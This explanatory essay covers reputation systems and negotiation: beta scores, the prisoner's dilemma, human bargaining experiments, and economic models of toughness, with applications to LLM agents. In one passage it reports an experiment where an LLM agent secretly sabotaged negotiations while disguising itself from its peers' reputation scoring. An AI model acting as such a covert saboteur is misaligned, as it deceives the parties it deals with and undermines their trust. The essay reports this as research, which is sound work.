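# Reputation and the exploitation of cooperative agents in negotiations and markets between AI agents

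## What is a reputation among agents, and what counts as exploiting a cooperative one?

A reputation is what others believe about an agent because of its past conduct, whether they saw that conduct, heard about it or read a score that sums it up. People, firms and software can all have reputations, including LLM agents, which are large language models set up to pursue a goal or act for an owner over several steps. If a shop's purchasing agent has paid forty suppliers in a row their asking price, the forty-first may learn this before naming a price. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* that firms have begun to use LLM agents in contract discussions and supplier negotiations.

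A good record may or may not help its owner. A supplier who learns that a buyer always deals fairly may relax and deal fairly in return, or may see the buyer as easy to overcharge.

Hoffman et al. (2009) distinguish reputation, the public's opinion of a person, group or organisation, from trust, one party's confidence in another for a given purpose. A buyer can trust a seller to ship on time and still doubt the seller's description of the goods. A reputation need not be accurate. Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002), in *Tough guys finish last*, call reputations socially constructed labels. They paired novices at random with more expert negotiators and told half the novices that their counterpart specialised in claiming value for himself. In similar studies described in the Program on Negotiation's *Let your reputation precede you*, experimenters assigned tough, cooperative or unknown reputations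 at random, and the invented labels changed both what people expected and how both sides fared.

### The parts of a reputation system

A reputation system collects reports of past conduct, combines them and shows the result to future partners. *Reputation Systems* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2000) uses the auction site eBay as its main example. After a sale, the buyer and seller could rate each other 1, 0 or −1 and leave a comment, and eBay showed a running total beside each user's screen name. A seller who would never meet the same buyer again still had a reason to behave well, because later buyers could see the total. The designer of such a system has to decide who observes the conduct, how to combine the reports and what to show.

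eBay relied on trading partners as observers, but their reports were imperfect. Some didn't file reports, and others kept quiet about a bad sale for fear of a bad rating in return, so moderate discontent went unrecorded. Sellers could also inflate their reputations by praising one another. Software can record some conduct without relying on people's reports, such as how long an expert takes to answer a question.

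Combining the reports can be as simple as subtracting the negative ones from the positive ones, which was eBay's method. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, derived a score from probability theory instead:

score = (positive reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)

The score estimates how likely the agent is to behave well next time, assuming that every probability between 0 and 1 was equally plausible before any reports came in. It is the mean of a beta distribution, which gives the score its name. An agent with no reports scores 1/2. Seven positive reports and one negative give 8/10, or 0.8. Fifty positive reports and no negative ones give 51/52, or about 0.98, while a single positive report gives only 2/3. A plain percentage would give both of these last two agents 100, ranking a newcomer with one positive report level with a seller who has fifty.

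One bad report has little effect on a long good record. After fifty positive reports, a first negative one lowers the score from 0.98 to 51/53, or 0.96, so an agent can build a good reputation and then exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other. A partial remedy is a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of every older report each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, fifty positive reports weigh about as much as ten, and one bad report lowers the score from 0.92 to 0.83. However, an honest agent then also gets less benefit from a long history. Jøsang and Ismail also show how to give more weight to reports from agents who have good reputations themselves.

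Sarker and colleagues adapted this score to LLM agents, using a forgetting factor of 0.9. Five parties negotiated over a series of projects while one of them secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each game, the agents counted the good and bad conduct they had seen in each counterpart, and the formula converted those counts into scores. Honest parties' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. The saboteur's score stayed close to the starting value of 0.5, because the agents reported far less negative evidence about it than positive evidence about the others. Bad reports were scarce on eBay too, but here the likelier cause was the saboteur's disguise rather than fear of revenge.

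Future partners usually see less information than the reputation system holds. Resnick and colleagues complained that a single number doesn't show whether the praise came from trivial sales or whether the people giving it were reliable. Users could also shed a bad record by registering under a new name, so Resnick and colleagues concluded that newcomers should be distrusted until they have paid an entry fee or accepted worse prices.

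### Toughness, honesty and cooperativeness

A "good reputation" in business may mean that someone drives a hard bargain, does not lie, or is pleasant to deal with and returns favours. Someone haggling over a used van can show one of these traits without the others.

A van's seller will accept no less than 8,000, and the buyer will pay up to 10,000. These are their reservation values, the worst deals they would accept rather than walk away. Any price in between leaves both better off, but they disagree about which price to set. When the seller lowers his price from 10,500 to 9,800, he makes a concession, giving up part of what he was asking for. A distributive tactic, such as an extreme opening demand, a threat to leave or a bluff about another buyer, is meant to claim a larger share of the gain. An integrative tactic is meant to increase the total gain. If the buyer says she needs the van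 by Friday and the seller says he is short of cash, they can trade quick delivery for immediate payment, and both do better at the same price.

Toughness describes how little a negotiator concedes, honesty whether he lies, and cooperativeness whether he offers or returns cooperation. Negotiators call some people tough but honest because a seller who never moves on price can still tell the truth about the state of the gearbox, just as an obliging seller can lie about it. The difference affects how others behave. SimanTov-Nachlieli, Har-Vardi and Moran (2020), in *When negotiators with honest reputations are less (and more) likely to be deceived*, found that a reputation for honesty curbed deception by the other side, and that a reputation for friendliness did not work the same way.

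LLM agents can also confuse toughness with bad faith. In the experiment by Sarker and colleagues, some honest parties were hard bargainers who held out for more than their minimum. A hard bargainer's vote against a reasonable proposal looks exactly like the saboteur's. When agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored one another by a fixed rubric of voting and proposing behaviour, the saboteur was the proposer in only 27 to 30% of their votes on proposers they distrusted. In most of those votes, the proposer was an honest hard bargainer.

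### The prisoner's dilemma

Cooperativeness is the hardest of the traits to study in a negotiation, where so much else is going on, and researchers often turn to a simpler setting. A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among LLM agents, use these payoffs, with the row agent's points first:

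| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two firms' agents might each have to decide whether to share sales data with the other. Each starts with 1 point, and an agent that shares gives up that point so that its partner gains 2. An agent that withholds its data ends with 3 points instead of 2 if its partner shares, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner withholds too. Each agent therefore does better by withholding, or defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, they end with 1 point each, when they could have had 2 by cooperating.

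Exploitation means gaining at a cooperative partner's expense by not returning the cooperation. In the table, it is the outcome where one agent defects and gets 3 points while the other cooperates and gets 0.

An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever its partner does, while a conditional cooperator cooperates only with those who cooperate. The best-known conditional rule is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. It depends on direct reciprocity, which is cooperation that lasts because the same two agents meet again. An agent that withholds its data today can expect its partner to withhold tomorrow. Indirect reciprocity is cooperation that lasts because third parties learn how an agent treated others, so agents that have not met before must rely on reputation instead of memories of each other.

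The scores described above penalize conditional cooperators for defecting against defectors. Imagine an agent that meets six cooperators and four known defectors and answers each in kind. If every cooperative move counts as a positive report and every defection as a negative one, its beta score is 7/12, or 0.58. An unconditional cooperator that met the same ten partners would score 11/12, or 0.92. The simple score thus ranks the agent that is easiest to exploit highest. That agent also leaves the punishment of defectors to others, which is why Tewolde and colleagues class players that always cooperate as second-order free riders. A fuller record could correct this. One version of the reputation mechanism in *CoopEval* shows an agent its partner's recent rounds. Another adds the earlier rounds of the players whom that partner had met, so the agent can see whether a past defection was against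 a cooperator or a known defector.

### Defensive and opportunistic defection

An agent can have different reasons for defecting against a partner with a spotless record. It may have expected the partner to cooperate and wanted the 3 points, or it may have disbelieved the record, expected a defection and preferred 1 point to 0.

When an agent uses a hard tactic or defects, its response is defensive if it does so because it expects the other side to do the same, and opportunistic if it does so because it expects the other side to cooperate or give way. Combining the two possible expectations with the two possible actions gives four cases. The number in each is the agent's payoff if its expectation proves right.

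| | Expects cooperation | Expects defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | Mutual cooperation (2) | Cooperation at a loss, as from an unconditional cooperator (0) |
| **Defects** | Opportunistic response (3) | Defensive response (1) |

The payoffs do not help an observer guess which kind of defection occurred. Suppose the agent believes its partner will cooperate with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so defecting is better by 1 point whatever the value of *p*. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) separates the incentive to defect against a cooperator (here 3 − 2) from the incentive to defect against a defector (here 1 − 0). Other researchers have called the corresponding motives greed and fear. In this game the two incentives are equal.

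Exploitation is an outcome and opportunism is a motive, so either can occur without the other. An agent that defects out of fear exploits its partner by mistake if the partner cooperates. When two opportunists meet and both defect, they get 1 point each and neither exploits the other.

Other agents would defect whatever they expected their partner to do. Such an agent may know that its partner will cooperate, but the partner's good record did not cause the defection. Testing the "because" in the definitions therefore requires comparing how often agents defect against partners with different records. If defection is defensive, it should become rarer when the partner's record gives convincing evidence of cooperation. If a good record attracts exploitation, defection should be more common against partners who have one than against strangers with no record.

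The distinction also applies to bargaining, where the hard act may be an inflated demand or a lie. Cramton and Dees (1993), in *Promoting Honesty in Negotiation*, attribute much of the deception in negotiation to "morally defensive" behaviour, in which people who suspect others of underhand tactics feel justified in protecting themselves. If so, a negotiator's believable reputation for honesty should remove much of other people's reason to lie, but it would not stop someone who lies because honest people are easy to fool.

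To tell exploitation from self-defence, a study has to measure or control beliefs. Asking people what they expect gives biased answers. In *Preferences and Beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2009) had the same people play both roles in a dilemma where one player moves first and the other replies. People's beliefs about how second movers would behave leaned towards what they themselves did in that role, and most then chose the best first move given those beliefs. Someone ready to exploit others will therefore tend to expect exploitation, and will look more defensive in a questionnaire than they are.

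Blanco and colleagues used a stronger control by telling first movers how often second movers actually cooperated. A person's own conduct as second mover still helped to predict their first move, so beliefs about others' cooperation could not be the whole explanation. The sequential game also helps because a second mover who defects after seeing her partner cooperate cannot be acting out of fear of being exploited in that round.

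A less direct method leaves beliefs alone and changes the payoffs. Gächter and colleagues designed eight one-shot games that independently varied the reward for defecting against a cooperator (the temptation) and the relative loss from cooperating with a defector (the risk). Both students and online workers cooperated less as the temptation grew, but neither group responded significantly to the risk. An earlier meta-analysis of 73 games by the economist Friederike Mengel had found an effect of risk, but it shrank and lost significance when Gächter and colleagues kept only the 36 games in which mutual cooperation brings the highest joint earnings. This is decent evidence that greed influences anonymous strangers more than fear does, but the results are for groups and don't show what any particular defector expected.

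A record matters more for software agents than for human traders. Resnick and colleagues report that around 2000, Amazon stopped importing sellers' eBay ratings after eBay protested, so a seller's reputation on one site was worth little elsewhere. Anyone with access to an LLM agent's logs can copy, search and share them with almost no effort. Copies of one model also tend to behave alike under the same instructions, so a counterpart who discovers that one copy gives way under pressure has learned something about the others, and can share it with every copy of its own agent. This similarity also lets researchers put identical copies of an agent before the same partner and change only the record. They can read the agent's written reasoning too. Tewolde and colleagues had a second model sort the reasoning behind each move into fifteen kinds of justification, but such reasoning is still the agent's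 own account of why it acted, and may be no more reliable than a person's answer to a questionnaire.

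## How do people negotiate against someone known to be tough, honest or soft?

In *Reputations in negotiation*, Glick and Croson (2001) studied how people adjust to a counterpart's record in a semester-long negotiation course, where students bargained with one classmate after another and learned what each was like. The students rated one another, and four reputations emerged. A liar-manipulator would do anything to gain an advantage. A tough-but-honest negotiator conceded little but told the truth. A nice-and-reasonable one was willing to make concessions, and a cream puff made concessions whatever the other side did.

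Students used hard tactics for two reasons. They used them against liar-manipulators and tough-but-honest negotiators to protect themselves from someone they expected to press hard, and against cream puffs to take advantage of them. Both the most feared negotiator in the class and the softest might therefore face an extreme opening demand.

Leigh Thompson, who teaches negotiation at Northwestern University, describes what is probably the same study in *Negotiation Tips*. She writes that people were much more likely to use aggressive tactics against known liars, and that it was far better to be known as tough but fair. A tough negotiator known to be honest thus seems to face less hostility than a known liar.

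The cream puff resembles the unconditional cooperator of the prisoner's dilemma. The nice-and-reasonable negotiator is harder to classify, because she is willing to make concessions but might stop if she got nothing back. If she would stop, she is closer to a conditional cooperator, and pushing her hard is less profitable.

A classroom study of this kind cannot show that the reputation caused the tactics. The students had earned their reputations, so a cream puff differed from her classmates in behavior as well as reputation. If she opened with a weak offer and gave ground at once, an opponent who had never heard of her might have pressed just as hard. Aggressive tactics could also have produced the reputation, since a student who happens to meet several aggressive opponents has more occasions to give way. The opponents' motives are also uncertain, because someone who makes an extreme demand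 of a cream puff may make extreme demands of everybody.

People are also poor judges of how much deception they face. Thompson followed negotiators for ten weeks and then asked them, anonymously, how often others had deceived, misled or lied to them. The average answer was a little over 40% of the time, but they said they had done this to others only about 20% of the time. If the members of a group bargain only with each other, the two averages should be about equal. The negotiators either suspected deceptions that never happened or failed to admit some of their own, and probably did both. Someone who overestimates deception will take defensive measures against people who meant no harm.

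### A tough reputation given at random

Tinsley and colleagues avoided the problem of earned reputations by inventing one. They told some novices that their counterpart in an email negotiation specialised in claiming value. These counterparts were on average no tougher than those of the other novices, so only the label differed between the two groups at the start.

Novices who had heard that their counterpart was tough judged the counterpart's intentions more harshly than the control group did. They also used more distributive tactics and fewer integrative ones, and their pairs ended with lower joint gains. Experienced negotiators in the control group used their skill to take more value for themselves, but those labeled tough failed to do so.

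Negotiators who guard information can miss a deal that would benefit both sides, even when nobody intends it. *The Origins of Reputation* (Anderson and Shirako, 2007) uses a classroom exercise in which the owner of a gas station needs at least $580,000 for it and an oil company's representative can pay no more than $500,000, so they can't agree on price alone. However, the owner wants part of the money to support himself while he looks for work after a two-year sailing trip. If the company promises him a job on his return, he can accept as little as $486,250, and both sides gain. To get that offer, he has to explain why he needs the money, but a seller who believes he is facing an expert in claiming value has good reason to hide that he will soon be out of work.

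The novices' reaction looks defensive, because they thought worse of the other side's intentions and hardened their own tactics, and nothing in the label suggested an easy victim. But the label implied skill as well as toughness, and a beginner might be wary of any expert.

Tinsley and O'Connor's later studies make that explanation less likely, because being described as skilled did no harm when the skill was collaboration. The studies randomly assigned negotiators tough, cooperative or unknown reputations. The Harvard Program on Negotiation reports that negotiators with the tough label did worse than those with an unknown reputation, while those known for effective collaboration got better deals than either.

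These later results are also good evidence that a cooperative reputation can earn trust instead of attracting exploitation. If people had treated the label mainly as a sign of weakness, negotiators who had it should have done worse than strangers. This is compatible with the treatment of cream puffs, because an effective collaborator is good at finding trades and may be quite unwilling to give anything away. The simulations also involved several issues, so a counterpart could gain by sharing information in return. When two people are haggling over a single price, there is much less to gain from sharing information and more to gain from asking a soft opponent for a lower price.

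### Tough conduct without a warning

The label experiments changed what people believed about a negotiator but not how the negotiator behaved. *Welcome to the Real World*, a 2018 paper by Mell, Lucas and Gratch, did the reverse by varying the behavior of automated agents that people bargained with and knew nothing about beforehand. The researchers recruited 290 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 225 after checking that participants had paid attention and noticed how their agent behaved.

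Each person had ten minutes to divide 20 items with an agent. Each side knew what the items were worth to itself but had to work out what the other side wanted. The tough agents opened by demanding nearly everything and conceded gradually if the person kept pushing. The fair agents offered even splits throughout and took the person's stated preferences into account. Some agents of each kind were polite and others were rude. One rude agent answered the complaint "Your offer sucks!" with "Well, so does your face!" None of the agents lied, and all of them answered questions about their preferences directly.

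The tough agents did well for themselves:

| | Agent's points | Person's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tough agent** | 36.6 | 24.7 | 61.3 |
| **Fair agent** | 32.1 | 30.1 | 62.2 |

The totals hardly differ, so nearly all of the tough agents' extra points came out of the other side's share. Rudeness had no significant effect on anyone's score.

The people in this experiment had no warning and only ten minutes to react, so the result does not necessarily contradict the finding that tough negotiators do badly. Siegel and Fouraker also reported experiments in 1960 in which one buyer and one seller bargained over price and quantity, and those who aimed higher earned more. Tough conduct can therefore raise a negotiator's own share of a single deal. However, a reputation for toughness lets the next counterpart prepare, and the experts in the experiment by Tinsley and colleagues lost their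 advantage because of their reputation. Such a reputation may also make others give in sooner because they expect no concessions. The design of that experiment could not reveal this benefit, but economists have modelled the possibility and tested it in the laboratory.

People who negotiated with a tough agent also became more willing to let software use misrepresentation and negative emotions on their behalf. Before and after the negotiation, Mell and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they had bought software to negotiate with other people for them, and to rate 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). Average willingness to authorise misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09 among participants who had met a tough agent and fell from 3.96 to 3.84 among those who had met a fair one. Willingness to authorise negative emotions, such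 as strategic anger, rose from 3.59 to 3.99 after a tough agent and fell from 3.93 to 3.50 after a fair one.

People who had faced a tough but honest agent became more willing to lie, but no more willing to bargain hard. The questions about tough bargaining covered extreme opening demands, which the tough agents had used, yet the type of agent made no difference to those answers. This suggests that participants did not simply copy what had been done to them.

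Mell and colleagues suggest that people respond to tough bargaining with toughness of their own, and that a first experience of real negotiation makes beginners tougher. The effect remained after they controlled for the points each person had earned, which rules out simple resentment at losing. But the lies would have been told to other people, who had done nothing tough. Perhaps participants took the tough agent as typical of strangers and responded defensively. Or they may have learned that ruthlessness works and wanted to use it themselves. The questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations.

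The result for lying is also statistically fragile. Although Mell and colleagues assigned the agents at random, the tough-agent group was less willing to lie by 0.33 points before meeting any agent. Afterwards it was more willing by 0.25 points, about one standard error of the difference. The effect therefore depends on comparing how much each group changed, and some of that change could be regression to the mean. The result for negative emotions is firmer, with a gap of 0.49 after the negotiation. Participants also only said what they would authorise, and nobody observed them lying.

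### An honest reputation, and what happens when it breaks

SimanTov-Nachlieli and colleagues used a model that divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity, and studied a positive reputation matching each part (proficient, friendly and honest). Earlier research had often failed to separate friendly reputations from honest ones. The honest reputation reduced deception more than the other two and increased people's trust in the counterpart's integrity.

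A friendly reputation probably gives less protection because a warm and considerate seller may still bluff about a rival offer. Such a reputation therefore does little to reduce the suspicion that Cramton and Dees blamed for much of the lying.

Fear is probably only part of the explanation, though. SimanTov-Nachlieli and colleagues found that how people expected to feel after lying played a role, as did a wish to return good treatment. Neither depends on being afraid of the counterpart. Both would also restrain someone who had noticed that an honest person makes a good target, which may be why honest reputations did not attract more lies. Neither motive would restrain a thoroughly opportunistic negotiator, and averages across participants cannot show how many were like that.

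When people found that a negotiator's honest reputation was false, its advantage disappeared, and in some conditions the negotiator would have done better without it. The beta score, by contrast, barely changes when a first bad report follows a long good record. Human negotiators seem to discard the record when a supposedly honest person lies, and perhaps resent having believed it. Timing may also matter. Volkema, Fleck and Hofmeister suggest in *Predicting Competitive Unethical Negotiating Behaviour and Its Consequences* that unethical tactics affect reputations most in the early stages, before trust has formed.

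In experiments, people seem to punish exposed liars rather than protect themselves or seek an advantage. *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000) used a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In the standard game, a rejection leaves both with nothing. Proposers had private information, so they could lie. Responders rejected offers from exposed liars more often than similar offers from truthful proposers or from liars who had not been found out. TheLATTER difference suggests that responders were reacting to the lies they knew about, and not just to something in the way liars make offers.

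A responder who turns down money to hurt a liar is punishing past conduct at her own expense, not protecting herself in that round or exploiting anyone. Alternatively, she may reject the offer because she suspects the liar of lying again and thinks the offer is less generous than it looks. Exposure had little effect on the liars' later behaviour, even though it led responders to reject more of their offers. Proposers were more deceptive when their private information would never be revealed, and most deceptive when they stood to profit most.

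### Does softness invite pressure?

In the classic 1965 experiment on this question, Shure, Meeker and Hansford had people play a bargaining game against a programmed pacifist that refused to use force even when the other player did. Many players exploited it, including some who had not planned to at the start. Because players had no reason to fear retaliation, their response was about as close to pure opportunism as an experiment can get. The pacifist was an extreme case, since it kept cooperating with players who abused it. A partner that withheld cooperation from them might have fared better.

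Softer people also tend to do worse in ordinary haggling. In *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, Barry and Friedman measured people's personalities and then had them bargain in simulations. Agreeable and extraverted people did worse when the parties were only dividing a fixed amount, and how much worse depended on negotiators' aspirations. Aspirations had also mattered in Siegel and Fouraker's experiments. Having a clear target may make an agreeable person harder to talk into concessions. The later paper *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive* reports a similar disadvantage for warm communication.

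These two papers show that soft negotiators get worse deals in distributive bargaining, but not that counterparts set out to exploit their softness. Personality and a warm tone are different from a reputation. Agreeable people, for example, may settle for less because they dislike conflict, even if the other side has noticed nothing about them.

Anderson and Shirako got a less discouraging result from 39 MBA students who negotiated in different pairings over a semester. The more agreeable students reached more integrative deals (a correlation of 0.40), but agreeableness had almost no relation to how much value they claimed for themselves (−0.09). With only 39 people, that second figure is compatible with anything from a moderate loss to a small gain. Most of the exercises also offered ways to increase the total value, unlike the bargaining in which Barry and Friedman found the handicap, so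 agreeable negotiators probably have the most to lose when price is the only issue.

### How closely does reputation follow conduct?

Negotiators who adjust to a counterpart's reputation are relying on beliefs that may be out of date or wrong. Anderson and Shirako tested this in three sets of MBA negotiation classes.

The largest group was 80 students who negotiated four times over four weeks, with random partners. After each negotiation, students privately rated how far their counterpart had tried to satisfy both sides' interests and whether the counterpart had behaved in a trustworthy way. Near the end of the course, everyone named the classmates they considered most trustworthy, most gentle-hearted, and most desirable to have on their side. A student's reputation for cooperativeness was the number of classmates who had named them in any of these categories, and the average was 2.4.

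The correlation between cooperative behaviour and this reputation was 0.29, so behaviour accounted for only about 8% of the differences in reputation. No single week's behaviour significantly predicted reputation, partly because students did not behave consistently. How cooperative a student seemed in one negotiation predicted almost nothing about how cooperative they would seem in the next, so a reputation could form only from their average behaviour across negotiations.

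Even the correlation of 0.29 may overstate how closely reputation follows behaviour. The classmates who rated a student's behaviour could nominate the same student later, so some of the correlation could come from the same people giving the same opinion twice. Instructors also made results unusually public by displaying each student's on a whiteboard after every exercise. Anderson and Shirako found that behaviour still predicted reputation after they took the negotiated results into account. But reputations may follow behaviour even more loosely in a large industry than among classmates who meet every week and can see each other's results.

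How much value students claimed for themselves had almost no correlation with their reputation for cooperativeness (−0.04). In the third group, which also named classmates who were ruthless, aggressive or likely to stretch ethical boundaries, claiming more did not significantly predict a selfish reputation either. A skilled negotiator can apparently claim a large share without acquiring the tough label that made the experts lose their advantage, as long as counterparts feel that he considered their interests.

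Attention mattered as much as behaviour, because visible people were easier to remember whatever they had done. In the second group, 39 students rated on the first day of class how well they knew each of the others. Those who were better known at the start received more nominations of every sort at the end, with a correlation of 0.57. They were more likely to gain a reputation for both cooperativeness (0.42) and selfishness (0.30).

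The third group, another 39 students, provided data on both how well known each student was and how they behaved. Among well-known students, cooperative behaviour strongly predicted a good reputation and selfish behaviour a bad one. Among students whom few classmates knew, behaviour over the semester had little effect on reputation. Well-known students did not behave more consistently than the others, so the difference seems to come from how closely people were watching them.

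News of bad conduct also seems to spread more readily than news of good conduct. Anderson and Shirako asked whether each nomination came from having negotiated with the person or from hearing about them from someone who had. Uncooperative behaviour predicted a selfish reputation almost as strongly among those who had only heard about it as among those who had experienced it. Cooperative behaviour had only a marginally significant effect on good reputation by word of mouth. The group had just 39 people, so this is only suggestive, but if it holds generally, people are more likely to learn through gossip who exploits others than who cooperates.

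A shared log of LLM agents' past deals would make obscure agents as easy to check as famous ones. Counterparts could also see concessions that a human opponent would soon have forgotten. This would help an agent that concedes only in return for something, but put at risk one that always gives way.

### How strong is the evidence for each kind of reputation?

The claim that a tough reputation reduces joint value has the best support, because Tinsley and colleagues assigned the label at random and measured both the tactics and the gains. But the losses occurred in negotiations where sharing information could create value. When there is only a fixed sum to divide, the other side's caution cannot shrink the total unless the talks break down, and a tough negotiator may well do better.

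There is less evidence about soft reputations. The cream puffs in Glick and Croson's class had earned that reputation through their behaviour, and people encountered Shure and colleagues' pacifist strategy during play. Tinsley and O'Connor did assign a cooperative label at random, but it described effective collaboration, and it helped the negotiators who had it. Researchers could test the effect of a soft reputation directly by telling half the participants that their counterpart always gives way in the end, keeping the counterpart's behaviour the same for everyone, and checking whether the informed half demands more. They would also need a label for someone who cooperates but retaliates, since whether a cooperative record attracts trust or exploitation may depend on whether the person is known to retaliate.

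Honesty is separate from toughness or softness, and it is harder to observe than concessions. A buyer can see immediately how far a seller has moved on price, but may not learn for months, if ever, whether a rival offer the seller mentioned was real.

Most of this evidence comes from students or online workers in simulated negotiations with little at stake. The experimenter also supplies any invented reputation, and participants have no particular reason to doubt it, whereas in business the person praising a negotiator may be a friend or a rival. Participants in the label experiments also could not build a record with the same counterpart over many deals. Someone who exploits a cream puff in a single exercise might hesitate to exploit a supplier they would need again next year.

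## When does a reputation for toughness pay?

In the label experiments, people who expected a tough opponent hardened their own tactics, and the opponent lost his usual advantage. Economic theorists have mostly studied the opposite reaction, in which a sensible counterpart may settle early on the tough opponent's terms because holding out against someone who never gives in wastes time. The theory began with a firm that wants to scare off its competitors.

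### The chain-store problem

A chain owns the only store in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing store, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that costs both of them money. The economist Reinhard Selten devised this game, and Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, reworked it. With numbers that fit their assumptions, the payoffs in each town are:

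| | Rival | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival stays out** | 0 | 2 |
| **Rival enters, chain shares** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Rival enters, chain fights** | −0.5 | −1 |

Selten showed that the chain cannot scare off later rivals by fighting in the early towns if everyone is rational and knows the payoffs. In the twentieth and last town, there are no later rivals to scare off, so the chain shares and the rival enters. Fighting in the nineteenth town cannot change that, so the chain shares in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain never fights.

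Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption by letting rivals suspect that the chain's owners enjoy a price war and will always fight. Suppose rivals put the chance of this at 10%. A rival who enters expects to earn 0.5 − *q*, where *q* is the probability of a fight, so he stays out whenever *q* is above one half. The 10% chance is too small to deter him by itself, but it gives an ordinary chain a reason to imitate one that always fights. If the chain shares a market even once, every later rival knows that it is ordinary and enters. If it fights in the first town, it loses 1 point but keeps the next sixteen rivals away, and earns 2 points for each.

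An ordinary chain would therefore certainly fight in any of the first sixteen towns, and the rivals stay away because they can work this out. The seventeenth rival stays out too, because the probability of a fight is still 0.8. The eighteenth faces a probability of only 0.4 and opens a store. With a hundred towns, the first 97 rivals would stay out.

The chain never has to fight in those early towns, and the rivals' estimate stays at 10% because they learn nothing about which kind of chain they face when no one enters. If the chain shares a market even once, it permanently loses its reputation, and later rivals enter because they expect it to give way.

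Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached similar conclusions from a different kind of uncertainty. In their model, a price war always costs the firm more than sharing the market, but rivals suspect that the firm may follow a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always sharing. A price war can benefit the firm even if it doesn't ruin the rival or recover its cost in that market, because it deters other competitors who hear about it. They also found that a reputation is worth more, and justifies a larger loss, when the firm can use it more often and cares more about future profits. A negotiator who will never deal with the same circle of people again therefore has little reason to accept a loss to build one.

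The rivals in these models only compare expected profits. They don't resent the chain's threats, and they have no reputations of their own to protect. Kreps and Wilson gave the rival a reputation in a second model, where a single rival can enter repeatedly and each side is unsure how tough the other is. Both may then keep fighting, each hoping the other will quit first, even when both are almost certain to lose money in the short run.

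### Bargaining when either side may be obstinate

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) builds a general theory of bargaining around this kind of contest. Two players divide a sum of 1. Each may be obstinate, which means she always demands the same share, accepts that much or more, and refuses anything less. Otherwise she is ordinary and wants as much money as she can get, preferably soon. Each player knows her own type but not the other's.

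Player 1 first names the share she wants. Player 2 can accept what is left or make an incompatible demand, one that brings the total to more than 1. In that case, both sides wait until one gives in and takes what the other's demand leaves. An ordinary player can make the same demand as an obstinate one and hope that the other side can't tell the difference.

Abreu and Gul show why an ordinary player gains little by proposing a compromise. Proposing one reveals that she is flexible while her opponent may still be obstinate, and if both sides can make offers frequently, she then accepts his full demand almost at once. The game becomes a war of attrition, in which delay hurts both sides but each holds out in the hope that the other will concede first.

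After the opening moment, each player gives in at a constant rate:

concession rate of player *i* = *r*ⱼ(1 − *a*ᵢ) / (*a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1)

Here *a*ᵢ is the share that player *i* demands, and *r*ⱼ is the opponent's discount rate, which measures how quickly money loses value for the opponent over time. The concession rate is the probability per unit of time that player *i* gives in, if neither player has done so yet.

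The formula comes from the opponent's choice between waiting and giving in. An opponent who gives in now gets 1 − *a*ᵢ, so she loses *r*ⱼ(1 − *a*ᵢ) per unit of time by waiting. If player *i* gives in instead, the opponent gains the amount in dispute, *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1. The formula gives the rate at which player *i* must concede for the opponent's expected gain from waiting to equal her loss. The opponent would never give in if player *i* conceded faster than this, and would give in immediately if player *i* conceded more slowly.

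Only ordinary players ever give in, so a player who is still holding out looks more and more likely to be obstinate. That probability is her reputation in this model, and it grows exponentially at her own concession rate. Both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. If player 1's got there first, an ordinary player 2 would realise that waiting was hopeless and give in at once. Player 1 would anticipate this and stop conceding shortly beforehand, so this could not be an equilibrium.

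Suppose both players demand 0.6 and have a discount rate of 0.1 per week, so money is worth about a tenth less after a week's delay. Each player then concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2 per week, or about an 18% chance of conceding in any given week. Player 1 has a 0.1 chance of being obstinate, and player 2 has only a 0.01 chance. At this rate, player 1's reputation for obstinacy would take 11.5 weeks to reach certainty, and player 2's would take 23.

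Player 2 has to close this gap at the start, so he gives in immediately with probability 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9. If he doesn't give in then, his reputation jumps from 0.01 to 0.1, level with player 1's. An ordinary player 1 gets 0.6 if he yields at once and otherwise expects only 0.4, so her average is 0.58. An ordinary player 2 expects 0.4. Player 1 does better because her initial reputation is ten times his, even though she is very probably bluffing.

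If both players had started with a reputation of 0.1, neither would have yielded at once, and each would have expected just 0.4. That is no more than either would get by yielding at once, because the losses from delay cancel out the gains from sometimes winning. In this model, a reputation for toughness helps a player only if it is stronger than the other side's.

A player's strength also depends on how much she demands. The next table changes only player 1's demand in the example, on the assumption that a larger demand leaves her chance of being obstinate at 0.1.

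| Player 1's demand | Chance that player 2 yields at once | Player 1's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |

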